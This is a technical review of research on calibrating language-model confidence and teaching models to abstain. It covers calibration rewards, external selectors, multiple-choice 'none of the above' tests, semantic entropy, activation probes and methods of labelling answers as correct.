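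Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had arrived at the same reward by adding a Brier term to the reward for correctness, a method they call reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. They also prove that the choice of term matters. The logarithmic score encourages honest confidence too, but its penalties have no limit. With it, an answer that has a 50 percent chance of being right earns −0.19 on average if the model reports 50 percent confidence. A deliberately absurd answer with a confidence of 0 earns 0, so the model would learn to give absurd answers.

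Damani and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, each with eight paragraphs. A third of the questions came with both paragraphs needed for the answer, a third with only one, and a third with neither. They then tested the model on HotpotQA and six other question sets.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Other sets, accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
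| None | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Same, with a separate classifier for confidence | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Calibration reward | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning raised accuracy by 23 percentage points but left the model's stated confidence useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. Training with the calibration reward produced nearly the same accuracy, and the model's stated confidence was informative even on unfamiliar questions. But calibration was much worse on those questions, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.21 compared with 0.03.

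Wu and colleagues trained only on mathematics, but they tested their version on SimpleQA as well as on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard mathematics problems. They also report how often a model would have chosen correctly between answering and abstaining at a threshold of 0.5. The model's score at a penalty of 1 can be calculated from this figure and its accuracy.

| Model | BeyondAIME accuracy | AUROC | Score | SimpleQA accuracy | AUROC | Score |
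|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 29.1% | 0.72 | −0.37 | 6.2% | 0.56 | −0.80 |
| Qwen3-4B, calibration reward | 39.5% | 0.90 | 0.18 | 5.8% | 0.70 | −0.40 |
| GPT-5 | 68.0% | 0.71 | 0.40 | 43.8% | 0.84 | 0.17 |

On mathematics, the small model became much better than GPT-5 at ranking its own answers, but GPT-5 still scored higher because it solved far more problems. The comparison somewhat favors the small model because it was trained, while GPT-5 was only prompted to state its confidence.

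Wu and colleagues describe calibration as a skill that transfers to new subjects. The SimpleQA results support this for ranking but not for deciding when to answer. At a threshold of 0.5, the trained model would still have answered at least 40 percent of the questions wrongly, and it would have done far better by declining everything. In 2025, Kalai and colleagues suggested that a small model can identify its limits more easily than a larger one, since a model with no knowledge of Māori can decline all questions in Māori. The Qwen model is right on 6 percent of SimpleQA questions and should be in a similar position, but neither version behaves that way.

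Training a model to decide whether to answer can work better than training it to report calibrated confidence. On MATH, Mohamadi and colleagues compared their separate models with one trained using a calibration reward like that of Damani and colleagues. The two approaches did equally well when wrong answers carried no penalty, and the separate models scored higher at every other penalty level.

### Teaching abstention without labels

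All these rewards require labeled correct answers. *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* replaces the labels with the model's own token probabilities, measured once before training. The method ranks the training questions by the average log-probability of the model's answer, then fine-tunes the model to say "I'm not sure" on the lowest-ranked questions and to repeat its own answer on the rest. A comparison version uses labels to teach the model to abstain on the questions it got wrong.

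On 700 test questions, the versions trained with and without labels had similar selective risk at roughly equal coverage for all six models, which ranged from 1 to 8 billion parameters. For instance, Llama-3.1-8B's share of wrong answers fell from 44.5 percent before training to 16.4 percent without labels and 14.9 percent with them. The test was too small to rule out a modest difference between the methods.

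The models made fewer errors but left most questions unanswered. The label-free Llama model answered 38 percent of the questions, for a score of about 0.13 at a penalty of 3, and Qwen3-4B answered only 9 percent. The method also can't detect errors that the model makes confidently, and it reinforces them because it trains the model to repeat any high-probability answer. In an analysis of the remaining mistakes, the model still answered 39 percent of all questions wrongly, and 36 of those 39 points were confident errors that the signal could not flag.

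### Leaving the threshold outside the model

Instead of using prompting or training, developers can let the model answer everything and have a separate program, a selector, apply the threshold. In their October 2026 comparison, Terven and colleagues tested this approach against reinforcement learning, and the selector had the lowest selective risk on TriviaQA. The scores per question, averaged over thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, also account for coverage. At threshold t, a right answer earns 1 − t, a wrong one earns −t, and not answering earns 0.

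| Method | TriviaQA | NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, with the threshold stated in the prompt | −0.141 | −0.279 |
| Best of four reinforcement-learning variants | 0.009 | −0.023 |
| Filter using the original model's own score | 0.024 | −0.031 |
| Filter using the selector | 0.042 | −0.012 |

The selector's lead over the plain filter on TriviaQA was consistent across three training runs, with a 99 percent interval of 0.010 to 0.026. Training three selectors took 1.9 hours, compared with 23.7 hours for the 12 reinforcement-learning runs. On NQ-Open, every method scored below zero. The selector ranked answers reasonably well, with an AUROC of 0.79, but it had been calibrated on TriviaQA, and too few of the answers it released were right.

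Moon found the same strength and weakness in a simpler external filter, which calibrates each model's self-evaluation score on labelled questions and compares the result with the threshold. When calibrated with labels from the test questions themselves, the filter answered 46, 17 and 4 percent of questions at thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, whereas models prompted with the option to reply "I abstain" answered 7 to 9 percent at every threshold. At 0.5, the filter scored higher than that prompt for all 12 versions. When Moon calibrated the filter on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, it answered 29 percent of the questions at a threshold of 0.75 and scored worse than never answering. When calibrated on PopQA and applied to TriviaQA, it answered too few questions, but this did not measurably lower its score at that threshold.

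## Abstention on multiple-choice questions

Multiple-choice questions make it easy to collect the confidence scores and correctness labels needed to test an external filter. The model's probabilities for the option letters can serve as confidence scores, and a grader can check answers against a key without judging whether two wordings mean the same thing. However, the options carry information, and a model can also pick the right one by luck.

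### Reading confidence from the option letters

A language model writes one token (a word, part of a word or a symbol) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. To get a confidence score, the evaluator gives the model the question with lettered options, ends the prompt with "Answer:" and reads the probabilities of the letters. Suppose A, B, C and D get 0.50, 0.20, 0.06 and 0.04. The other 0.20 belongs to tokens that aren't option letters, such as the first word of a sentence. Dividing each letter's probability by the letters' total of 0.80 gives 0.625, 0.25, 0.075 and 0.05, so the model's answer is A with a confidence of 0.625.

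This works best if the model sees the options. *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (2020) computed probabilities over a short list of candidate answers instead of all possible text. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, explained why the list should appear in the prompt. Without it, the right answer's probability is spread over different wordings, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president", whereas a letter is a single token. With lettered options, their largest model (52 billion parameters) was well calibrated on BIG-Bench, a broad collection of tests.

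A chat version of their model looked badly calibrated until they divided its raw scores by a temperature of 2.5. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, needed a temperature of 4.1 for OpenAI's GPT-4o. A temperature of 4.1 lowers a confidence of 99 percent, with the rest spread evenly over three other options, to 57 percent.

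The option probabilities also give a different measure of uncertainty, the number of options that remain plausible. Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, find this number with a conformal method. They use labelled questions to set a threshold that the correct option's probability meets 90 percent of the time. If the threshold is 0.06, they keep every option with a probability of at least 0.06 on a new question, and this set should contain the right answer about 90 percent of the time. In the example above, they would keep A, B and C, which suggests that the model should abstain.

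Letter probabilities can't guide abstention if the interface doesn't return them, and they work poorly if the model reasons before it answers. The reasoning has usually settled on an option before the model writes the letter, so the letter's probability is often close to 1 even if the reasoning is wrong. One substitute is to run the model repeatedly and count how often it chooses each option, much as Nakkiran and colleagues did with free-form answers. Asking the model to rate its confidence takes less computation but can be uninformative. In *Comparison of GPT-4o With Human Performance*, GPT-4o got 88 of 120 questions right on a Polish exam for vascular surgeons, but its confidence ratings from 1 to 5 were not strongly associated with whether its answers were right.

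### Correcting for guesses

On a question with k options, a blind guess is right 1/k of the time, so a model that knows nothing scores 25 percent on a four-option test. The classic correction subtracts a fraction of a point for each wrong answer:

corrected score = right answers − wrong answers / (k − 1)

With four options, the penalty for a wrong answer is one third of a point, so a blind guess scores 1/4 − 3/4 × 1/3 = 0 on average, the same as abstaining. If a model knows 60 of 100 answers and guesses the rest, it gets about 70 right and 30 wrong, and the penalty brings its score back to about 60.

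The classic correction for guessing on four-option questions deducts one third of a point for each wrong answer, so answering gains points on average when the model's confidence is above 0.25. The most likely of four options always has a probability of at least 0.25, so a calibrated model never gains by abstaining. The correction only removes the reward for blind guessing. Testing abstention requires a higher penalty, such as 1 point, at which a blind guess loses half a point on average.

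The correction also assumes that a model either knows the answer or has no idea. Kumaran and colleagues used a question about who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, with the options Linus Pauling, Michael Sugeno, Kazuo Tanaka and Golden Gate. Golden Gate isn't a person and Pauling died in 1994, so someone who has never heard of the award can get it right half the time by guessing between the other two, which earns a third of a point on average after the correction. *Re-Evaluating the Appropriateness of the "Don't Know" Response Option* discusses the opposite concern about tests of people, that those who can rule out one or two options may still tick "don't know", which hides their partial knowledge.

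Option order also affects accuracy. In *Do LLMs Know When to NOT Answer?* (Madhusudhan, Yadav and colleagues, 2024), Mistral 7B with a plain prompt got 45.4 percent of questions right when the correct option was in one of the three middle positions and 50.4 percent when it was first or last. GPT-4 Turbo went from 70.6 to 72.6 percent. Abstention rates hardly changed. An evaluator can reduce the effect by shuffling the options several times and averaging each answer's probability across the different orders.

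### GPT-4o with a fifth option

Kumaran and colleagues tested whether a model's confidence affects its decision to abstain. They turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into four-option questions, using another model to write the wrong options. They first had GPT-4o answer all the questions and recorded the probability it assigned to each option. They then gave it the same questions with a fifth option for abstaining.

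GPT-4o's confidence in the first round predicted whether it would abstain in the second much better than the question's difficulty or wording did. A rise of 10 percentage points in confidence lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 percentage points, and at 77 percent confidence the model was equally likely to answer or abstain. But its choices about when to abstain did not improve its accuracy much.

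| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four options | 63.7% | 36.3% | – | 63.7% |
| With the abstention option | 30.0% | 13.4% | 56.6% | 69.1% |

Abstaining reduced GPT-4o's right answers by about 34 percentage points and its wrong ones by 23, so it raised the score only if the penalty for an error was more than about 1.5 points. Under the classic correction, the score fell from 0.52 to 0.26 per question. GPT-4o's abstention depended on its confidence, but it used that confidence poorly. Simply abstaining whenever its first-round confidence was below a threshold would probably have worked much better, since those confidences had an AUROC of 0.90 on a separate set of questions.

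To test for a causal effect, the researchers altered the internal activity of another model, Google's Gemma 3 27B. They took the average difference in activity between 25 high-confidence and 25 low-confidence questions and added or subtracted it as the model processed new questions. Abstention ranged from 66.5 percent with the strongest push towards low confidence to 7.0 percent with the strongest push towards high confidence. The researchers had defined confidence here as the gap between the probability of the best answer and that of the abstention option, so the added signal may partly be an inclination to pick that option, whatever the model's confidence. The accuracy of the answers given changed little, from 59.2 percent at the low-confidence end to 53.7 percent at the other, so the extra abstentions were not well chosen.

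When the prompt stated a threshold, GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, but it abstained far too often. When its confidence was 80 percent, it abstained half the time at a threshold of only about 46 percent. The thresholds at first had little effect on Gemma, so the researchers tried 20 rewordings of the prompt and kept the one that made it abstain every time at a threshold of 100 percent. They also excluded Llama 3.1 70B from the analysis because it had abstained on only 4 percent of questions when free to choose. Their conclusion that confidence drives abstention therefore applies to models that abstain reasonably often, when the prompt gets them to abstain.

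### "None of the above" and "I don't know"

The prompt with the fifth option said that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them had one. It instructed the model to choose 5 if no answer was clearly correct. GPT-4o could therefore choose 5 either because it rejected the other four options or because it couldn't tell which was right.

"None of the above" is a claim about the options that can be checked against the answer key, whereas "I don't know" is a report about oneself that can't be checked that way. Someone who knows that Canberra is the capital of Australia should confidently choose "none of the above" if the only cities listed are Sydney, Melbourne and Perth. Someone who has no idea should choose "I don't know" whether or not Canberra is listed. Test designers can therefore distinguish the two replies by removing the correct option from some of the questions.

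| Reply | Correct option present | Correct option removed |
|---|---|---|
| One of the listed answers | right or wrong | wrong |
| "None of the above" | wrong | right |
| "I don't know" | abstention | abstention |

A model can answer an ordinary multiple-choice question by picking the best option, but to use "none of the above" well, it has to judge whether each option is true. Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option of each question with "none of the above", and both accuracy and calibration fell considerably on MMLU. The model chose the new option too rarely, and 20 worked examples in the prompt didn't help. But the same model was well calibrated when judging one proposed answer at a time as true or false.

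In 2024, Madhusudhan and colleagues built Abstain-QA, a set of 2,900 questions from MMLU, PopQA and a new set on Carnatic music, a classical tradition of southern India. They replaced the correct option with a plausible wrong one in half of the questions, and included the option "I Don't Know/None of the above" in all of them. The table shows results for GPT-4 Turbo with a plain prompt and with one in which they asked for step-by-step reasoning and warned about the consequences of errors. The fourth column is derived from the abstention rates they report.

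| Questions | Prompt | Right, correct option present | Chose the merged option, correct option present | Chose the merged option, correct option removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | plain | 91% | 8% | 84% |
| PopQA | reasoning and warning | 82% | 17% | 100% |
| MMLU | plain | 77% | 2% | 26% |
| MMLU | reasoning and warning | 79% | 8% | 59% |
| Carnatic music | plain | 48% | 8% | 33% |
| Carnatic music | reasoning and warning | 33% | 53% | 85% |

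On MMLU, the second prompt made GPT-4 Turbo much better at noticing that the answer was missing, with no loss of accuracy. On Carnatic music, it mainly made the model choose the merged option more often, whether or not a correct option was present. The model chose it on half of the questions that still had a correct option. Because the merged option combines two replies, we can't tell whether those choices were false claims about the options or reasonable admissions of ignorance.

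*LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) uses two follow-up questions to help determine why a model chose "Unknown". One removes that option and tells the model to pick from the rest, which shows whether it could have answered. The other asks whether the model found the question too hard or whether nobody could determine the answer.

Models can confuse these reasons even when the options are separate. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model trained to abstain that was asked what a vaccine vial monitor indicates. It chose "I Don't Know" over "None of the above", with the explanation that the question lacked context. The paper counts this as a correct abstention, but the question had a correct option, so the explanation wrongly attributed a gap in the model's knowledge to a flaw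 in the question.

### Medical exams with the answer removed

In *CLEAR*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested the two replies separately and together. They gave 17 models questions from two medical exam sets and a set of difficult real cases published by the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. In each question, they replaced the correct option with "None of the Above", "I don't know" or "I need assistance", leaving three wrong answers. On the real cases, GPT-5.2 chose "None of the Above" about 50 percent of the time, "I don't know" about 25 percent and "I need assistance" about 20 percent. Choosing at random would give 25 percent. The order was the same for the models as a group.

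The "I don't know" version is a slightly odd test, because that reply is false if the model knows the missing answer. Offering both replies avoids this problem. Guo and colleagues told the models to choose "None of the Above" if they could confidently rule out every answer and "I don't know" if they weren't certain. On average, the models chose "I don't know" on only 5 to 9 percent of questions and a wrong answer on 52 to 71 percent, depending on the question set. GPT-5.2 chose "I don't know" less than 1 percent of the time. This is good evidence that the models seldom express uncertainty even when they have a separate option for it.

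Guo and colleagues also report that merely adding an "I don't know" option makes some models choose more wrong answers. For GPT-5.2 the changes were small and inconsistent. Its rate of wrong answers rose 3 percentage points on the real cases and fell 2 points on one of the exams, with 400 questions in each set.

Their main measure is the "humility deficit", a model's accuracy when the correct option is present minus its rate of choosing "None of the Above" when it is absent. They find that the deficit generally grows with model size. Part of that growth is automatic, since a small model that guesses has low accuracy and so can't have a large deficit. Another weakness is that "None of the Above" was correct whenever it appeared on its own, so a model that always chose it would have answered all of those questions correctly. An experiment on people, *Does Using None-of-the-Above (NOTA) Hurt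 Students' Confidence?*, avoided this by making the option correct only 20 percent of the time.

Removing the correct option doesn't always make the remaining ones wrong. According to The Decoder's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning and are just matching patterns, study finds*, researchers led by Suhana Bedi similarly replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers" in 100 medical exam questions and had a clinician check them. The new option was the only correct choice in 68. On those questions, DeepSeek's model made six errors, ChatGPT 18 and Meta's Llama 26, as Scimex's *AI may be good at parroting medical answers* reports. The question in *CLEAR*'s real cases is "What would you do next?", so some of the wrong answers may be defensible, because the second-best step may be reasonable once the best is removed.

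More recent results for stronger models are also more encouraging. *Large Language Models lack essential metacognition for reliable medical reasoning* (Griot, Hemptinne and colleagues, 2025) introduced MetaMedQA, which tests whether models notice a missing answer and recognise a question that can't be answered. All twelve models tested had serious weaknesses. *Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026) repeated the test on 1,373 questions with two newer models.

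| | GPT-4.1 nano | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 56.4% | 84.9% |
| Missing answers noticed | 19.1% | 67.8% |
| Unanswerable questions recognised | 25.9% | 56.2% |
| AUROC of stated confidence | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.28 | 0.06 |

GPT-5.5 was much better on every measure, so a more capable model can be better at rejecting a set of wrong options. When the correct answer was missing, it still failed to notice a third of the time. Its detection rates for missing answers and unanswerable questions also don't measure how often it rejected a good question.

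Machcha and colleagues kept the correct option but removed key facts from the question, as when a patient leaves something out. Human reviewers judged that abstaining was appropriate for 78 percent of a sample of these questions. The models abstained on only 13 percent of the questions where abstaining was appropriate, and 71 percent of their abstentions were appropriate. Machcha and colleagues conclude that models rarely abstain unnecessarily, but abstaining at random would have been appropriate 78 percent of the time, so the sample is no evidence that the models chose the right questions to abstain on. The sample was also probably tiny, since the exact percentages match 49 questions with seven abstentions.

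They also found that adding an abstention option increased uncertainty more than removing key facts did. They measured uncertainty by the number of options the model couldn't rule out, so part of the increase may come from having one more option to count.

### Taking the options away

A model that abstains well on multiple-choice questions may not do so on questions without options. Suppose a model is asked a question without options, gives the right name a probability of 30 percent, and spreads the rest over names that aren't among the options in the multiple-choice version. When shown those options, its confidence in the right name could be close to 100 percent. Both figures could be well calibrated, but a confidence threshold that suits one format wouldn't suit the other.

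There is some evidence that a model's confidence depends on the options it is given. Kumaran and colleagues could predict Gemma's multiple-choice confidence fairly well from its internal activity just before it answered, but hardly at all from its activity at the end of the question, before it had read the options. Kadavath and colleagues found that their model was well calibrated when judging whether supplied answers were true, but poorly calibrated when judging its own free-form answers, unless the prompt included worked examples.

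A few studies have asked GPT-4 the same questions in both formats. *Metacognition of ChatGPT in confidence judgements* used 20 general knowledge questions about Japan. *Assessing ChatGPT 4.0's Capabilities in the United Kingdom Medical Licensing Examination (UKMLA)* used 191 exam questions, and *The temporal changes in GPT-4 performance on UKMLA practice questions* repeated that test later.

| Questions | Right with options | Right without options |
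|---|---|---|
| Japan, four options | 88% | 78% |
| UK medical exam, first round | 88% | 68% |
| UK medical exam, second round | 94% | 82% |

Accuracy was 10 to 20 percentage points lower without answer options. The first UK study also suggests that the format changes how often a model gives a definite answer. In that study, GPT-4 gave no indeterminate answers when it had the options. Without them, 33 percent of its answers to questions about managing a patient's care were indeterminate and 16 percent were wrong, so about a quarter of its definite answers were wrong.

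These comparisons mainly measure accuracy, so there is little evidence that abstention carries over when the options are removed. A direct test would let a model abstain in both formats, then check whether the questions it declines with options are the ones it gets wrong without them. The comparisons closest to this test all use GPT-4, which is now an old model.

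## Confidence and correctness in short free-form answers

Confidence and correctness are both harder to measure in short free-form answers than in multiple-choice ones. The model spreads its probability for a single answer over different wordings, such as "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris". A person or a program also has to judge whether the model's wording agrees with the reference answer, because there is no option letter to check against a key.

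### The probability of a string

The simplest confidence score is sequence likelihood, the probability the model gave to the exact tokens it wrote. It is the product of the token probabilities, and researchers usually work with its logarithm:

log p(answer) = Σ log p(token, given the question and the earlier tokens)

Suppose a model assigns 95 percent probability to Paris, split among the three wordings, with 40 percent on "Paris", 35 percent on "It's Paris" and 20 percent on the full sentence. For the year of an obscure treaty, it assigns 45 percent to "1912" and spreads the rest over other years. Sequence likelihood then ranks the guess of "1912" above any wording of the Paris answer.

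Length distorts the score too, because every extra token multiplies it by a number below 1. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each have a likelihood of 0.35, while three tokens at 0.8 have 0.51. Length normalisation divides the log-likelihood by the number of tokens, which amounts to taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities, here 0.9 and 0.8. (Many papers report the inverse of this mean, called perplexity.)

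Averaging over tokens can make a guess look confident. A model that writes just "1912" with a probability of 0.2 scores 0.2. If it puts the same guess at the end of a sentence whose seven other tokens have a probability of 0.99 each, the score rises to 0.81, though the model is no surer of the year. Farquhar and colleagues use length normalisation but note that it has little theoretical justification.

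### The model's verdict on its own answer

A different approach is to show the model the question and its answer and ask whether the answer is true. The reply is a single token, so different wordings no longer divide the probability. Terven and colleagues compute this score, often called P(True), from the raw scores that the model gives to the two possible replies:

P(True) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = raw score of "True" − raw score of "False"

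A difference of 2, for example, gives 0.88. On 1,784 TriviaQA answers from Qwen3-14B, the score had an AUROC of 0.779 but a Brier score of 0.314, worse than the 0.25 from reporting 50 percent every time. Terven and colleagues replaced z with αz + β and fitted the two constants on 500 other labelled questions. The Brier score fell to 0.189 and the AUROC, as expected, didn't change. The selector, their copy of the model trained on labelled answers, improved the ranking, with an AUROC of 0.852.

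The model can also output its confidence as a number, such as "80 percent". This works even through interfaces that return no token probabilities. Terven and colleagues cite work by Xiong and colleagues, who found that stated confidence is often too high and that different ways of asking for it vary in how much they help. Newer models may do better, as GPT-5.5 did on medical exam questions, but those questions were multiple-choice.

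### Turning free text into options

In 2023, Ren and colleagues tried to make a model's confidence in free-text answers as well calibrated as its confidence in multiple-choice option letters. PaLM-2 wrote four answers to each of the 817 TruthfulQA questions, and the researchers removed duplicates. They then either gave the model its answers as lettered options or showed it one answer at a time and asked for a yes or no. Each method picked one answer and gave it a confidence score. A version of GPT-3 fine-tuned on human judgements labelled the answers for correctness. It predicts human verdicts on truthfulness with 90 to 95 percent accuracy.

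Answer options written by the model itself cause problems that a prepared exam avoids. If two of the four answers are true, they split the probability, so the chosen answer gets a lower probability than it would alone. Ren and colleagues therefore used the letter's score before normalisation across the options. If all four answers are false, the model still has to pick one, so they added "None of the above" and treated a high probability for that option as a sign that the chosen answer was wrong. They also tried a hybrid that picked the answer by letter and took its confidence from the yes-or-no check.

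| Score | Accuracy of chosen answers | AUROC | Selective area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence likelihood | 48.2% | 0.398 | 0.336 |
| Length-normalised likelihood | 52.8% | 0.501 | 0.422 |
| Option letter | 58.3% | 0.532 | 0.486 |
| Option letter, scored by "None of the above" | 58.1% | 0.726 | 0.566 |
| Yes-or-no check | 59.1% | 0.738 | 0.582 |
| Hybrid | 58.3% | 0.738 | 0.574 |
| Hybrid, minus the probability of "None of the above" | 58.1% | 0.753 | 0.581 |

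The selective area is the area under the accuracy-abstention curve, so higher is better. Two changes to the option-letter method improved AUROC with almost no change in accuracy. AUROC rose from 0.532 to 0.726 when the model could reject all its own answers, and to 0.738 when the confidence came from the yes-or-no check.

The yes-or-no check's selective area was 0.001 better than that of the method with the best AUROC, partly because the check picked slightly more accurate answers. That difference is far too small to matter on 817 questions. Each method could also choose different answers, so differences in AUROC may not come from the scores alone.

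The areas look too low. Even a random ranking should have an area equal to the model's accuracy, and most of these scores did much better than random. The numbers would make sense if the curves stopped at an abstention rate of about 80 percent, so the areas are best compared only with one another.

The success on TruthfulQA did not extend far. With GPT-3, the best score the researchers could compute had an AUROC of 0.517, compared with 0.405 for sequence likelihood. When PaLM-2 summarised Reddit posts, the best score had an AUROC of only 0.552. Noisy labels may explain part of that result, since the model that graded the summaries predicted human ratings with only 71 percent accuracy. The yes-or-no prompt for TruthfulQA also asked whether the answer was "factual, informative, unbiased, and safe", not just whether it was true.

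### Agreement between samples

If a model is guessing, its answer will probably change when it is asked again, so an evaluator can sample several answers and measure how far they agree. Nakkiran and colleagues grouped answers with the same meaning and measured agreement as the share of answers in the largest group. Semantic entropy instead measures how spread out the answers are across all the groups.

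Farquhar and colleagues sampled ten answers per question. They put two answers in the same group if each implied the other in the context of the question, with GPT-3.5 judging the implications. The score is the entropy of the groups:

semantic entropy = −Σ p(group) × ln p(group)

One of their examples concerns sotorasib, a cancer drug that targets a mutant protein called KRAS G12C. A model sometimes named this target and sometimes named another mutant, G12D. Suppose it gives these five answers:

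| Sample | Answer | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | KRAS G12C | G12C |
| 2 | It targets KRAS G12C. | G12C |
| 3 | Sotorasib inhibits the mutant protein KRAS G12C. | G12C |
| 4 | KRAS G12D | G12D |
| 5 | The target is KRAS G12D. | G12D |

The two groups hold 60 and 40 percent of the samples, so the semantic entropy is

−(0.6 × ln 0.6 + 0.4 × ln 0.4) = 0.673

The entropy would be 0 if all five answers had the same meaning, and ln 5, or 1.609, if they had five different meanings. Without grouping by meaning, the entropy would be 1.609 here too, because all five strings differ.

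This version only counts samples, so it works without token probabilities. The standard version adds up the probabilities of the strings in each group. If the five strings have probabilities of 0.20, 0.12, 0.08, 0.06 and 0.04, the groups total 0.40 and 0.10. Dividing by their sum gives 0.8 and 0.2, and the entropy is 0.500. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two versions performed about equally well.

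Semantic entropy is a score for the question, not for a particular answer. The evaluator grades a separate sample, drawn at a low temperature so that it is close to the model's most likely reply. The semantic entropy is 0.673 whether that sample is G12D or G12C. The share of samples that agree with the graded answer would distinguish the two cases, since it is 0.4 for G12D and 0.6 for G12C.

Farquhar and colleagues compared semantic entropy with other methods on 30 combinations of models and question sets, using models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over the strings and 0.698 for P(True) with worked examples and the other sampled answers in the prompt. The advantage over P(True) may be smaller for today's models, since P(True) seemed to improve with model size.

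The grouping can also go wrong. A model asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service answered "1998" once and "1 October 1998" twice. The grouping step treated these as different meanings, so the method wrongly flagged the answer. Li and Du (2026) object in *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* that the result can also depend on the order of the samples, because the procedure compares each new answer with only one member of each existing group.

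Suppose the judge accepts "October 1998" as equivalent to both "1998" and "1 October 1998", but doesn't accept those two as equivalent to each other. If "October 1998" comes first, all three answers join one group and the entropy is 0. If "1998" comes first, "1 October 1998" starts a second group and the entropy is 0.637. Li and Du instead let each answer belong partly to several groups, according to its similarity to the others. They report more stable scores, especially with few samples.

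### Errors that the model repeats

If all five samples had been G12D, the semantic entropy would be 0, just as it would if all five had been G12C. Sampling shows how much a model's answers vary, and a false belief can be as stable as a true one. Taking more samples doesn't help, because a model that gives one wrong answer 95 percent of the time looks the same as a model that gives the right answer 95 percent of the time.

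Farquhar and colleagues do not intend their method to detect such errors. It targets "confabulations", which they define as wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. But they count every wrong answer when computing AUROC, so the good results suggest that confabulations were common in the models they tested.

Agreement across samples may be less useful for detecting errors in larger models. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) reports that as models grow, inconsistent errors become much rarer, while errors that a model repeats across samples stay as frequent or become more so. Agreement scores would then miss a growing share of the remaining errors. All four types of detector in the study performed poorly on repeated errors. Adding evidence from a second model's internal activations improved detection considerably, because different models often repeat different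 errors.

### Probes on internal activations

A probe is a small classifier that predicts from a model's internal activations whether its answer is correct. Unlike an agreement score, a probe learns from labelled answers, so it can in principle flag an error that the model always repeats. But what it learns may not carry over to other questions. In Farquhar and colleagues' comparison, the probe had an average AUROC of 0.687 and did worse when its training and test questions came from different datasets.

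In March 2026, Phillips and colleagues tested whether a probe could catch the errors that semantic entropy misses. Their probe is a logistic regression on the activations at the last token before the answer. A second logistic regression combines the probe's output with the entropy score. For each model and dataset, they used 700 questions for training, 150 for choosing thresholds and 150 for testing. The AUROCs on TriviaQA were as follows.

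| Model | Semantic entropy | Probe | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.884 | 0.813 | 0.863 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.844 | 0.888 | 0.910 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.752 | 0.752 | 0.785 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.823 | 0.750 | 0.796 |

Adding the probe to semantic entropy helped Qwen and Gemma, but semantic entropy alone was better for Llama and Ministral. Across all three datasets, the combination raised AUROC in only 5 of 12 cases, but it lowered the excess area under the risk-coverage curve, which is an improvement, in 7 of 12. On biomedical questions, Ministral's AUROC fell from 0.811 to 0.791 while its excess area improved from 0.132 to 0.114. This fits the purpose of the probe, which can separate answers that all have zero entropy. These are the most confident answers, and errors among them add the most excess area.

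Phillips and colleagues describe the gains as consistent, which is fairer for the scores that need less compute than semantic entropy. Adding the probe to length-normalised likelihood raised AUROC in 10 of 12 cases. The worst result from adding it to semantic entropy came from Ministral on hard medical questions, where entropy alone had an AUROC of 0.772, the probe 0.569 and the combination 0.628. This may be partly because the combining step was trained on the same 700 questions as the probe. The probe looks better on those questions than it is, so the combining step may have given it too much weight. With only 150 test questions, many of the smaller differences could also be due to chance.

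### Deciding whether an answer is correct

Every AUROC above depends on the correctness labels. Exact match, the strictest way to produce them, ignores only differences such as capital letters. In the audit by Terven and colleagues, the reviewer confirmed all 64 answers that exact match had marked right, but found that 40 of the 62 it had marked wrong were correct.

Word overlap is more lenient. The usual measure, ROUGE-L, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in the answer and the reference, with gaps allowed:

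ROUGE-L = 2 × matched words / (words in answer + words in reference)

An evaluator accepts an answer if its F1 score for word overlap with the reference is above a threshold, often 0.3 or 0.5. With the reference "Paris", the correct answer "The capital of France is Paris" scores 2/7, or 0.29, and fails at either threshold. With the reference "1 October 1998", the wrong answer "2 October 1998" scores 4/6, or 0.67, and passes at both.

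A variant measures only the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer. Extra words then don't lower the score, but "either Paris or Lyon" also passes, whichever city is correct.

Entailment models check whether one text implies another. If the evaluator requires the reference to imply the answer, a correct answer fails if it adds a fact that the reference lacks. Grading models can make the same mistake, depending on their instructions. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 900 answers from three small models to questions from TriviaQA, HotpotQA and TruthfulQA. A human annotator checked each answer, looking up facts where necessary, and counted it as wrong if it contradicted the reference or contained a specific false detail. If the reference is "Paris", for example, "Paris, the capital of France"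 counts as right but "Paris, founded in 1887" does not.

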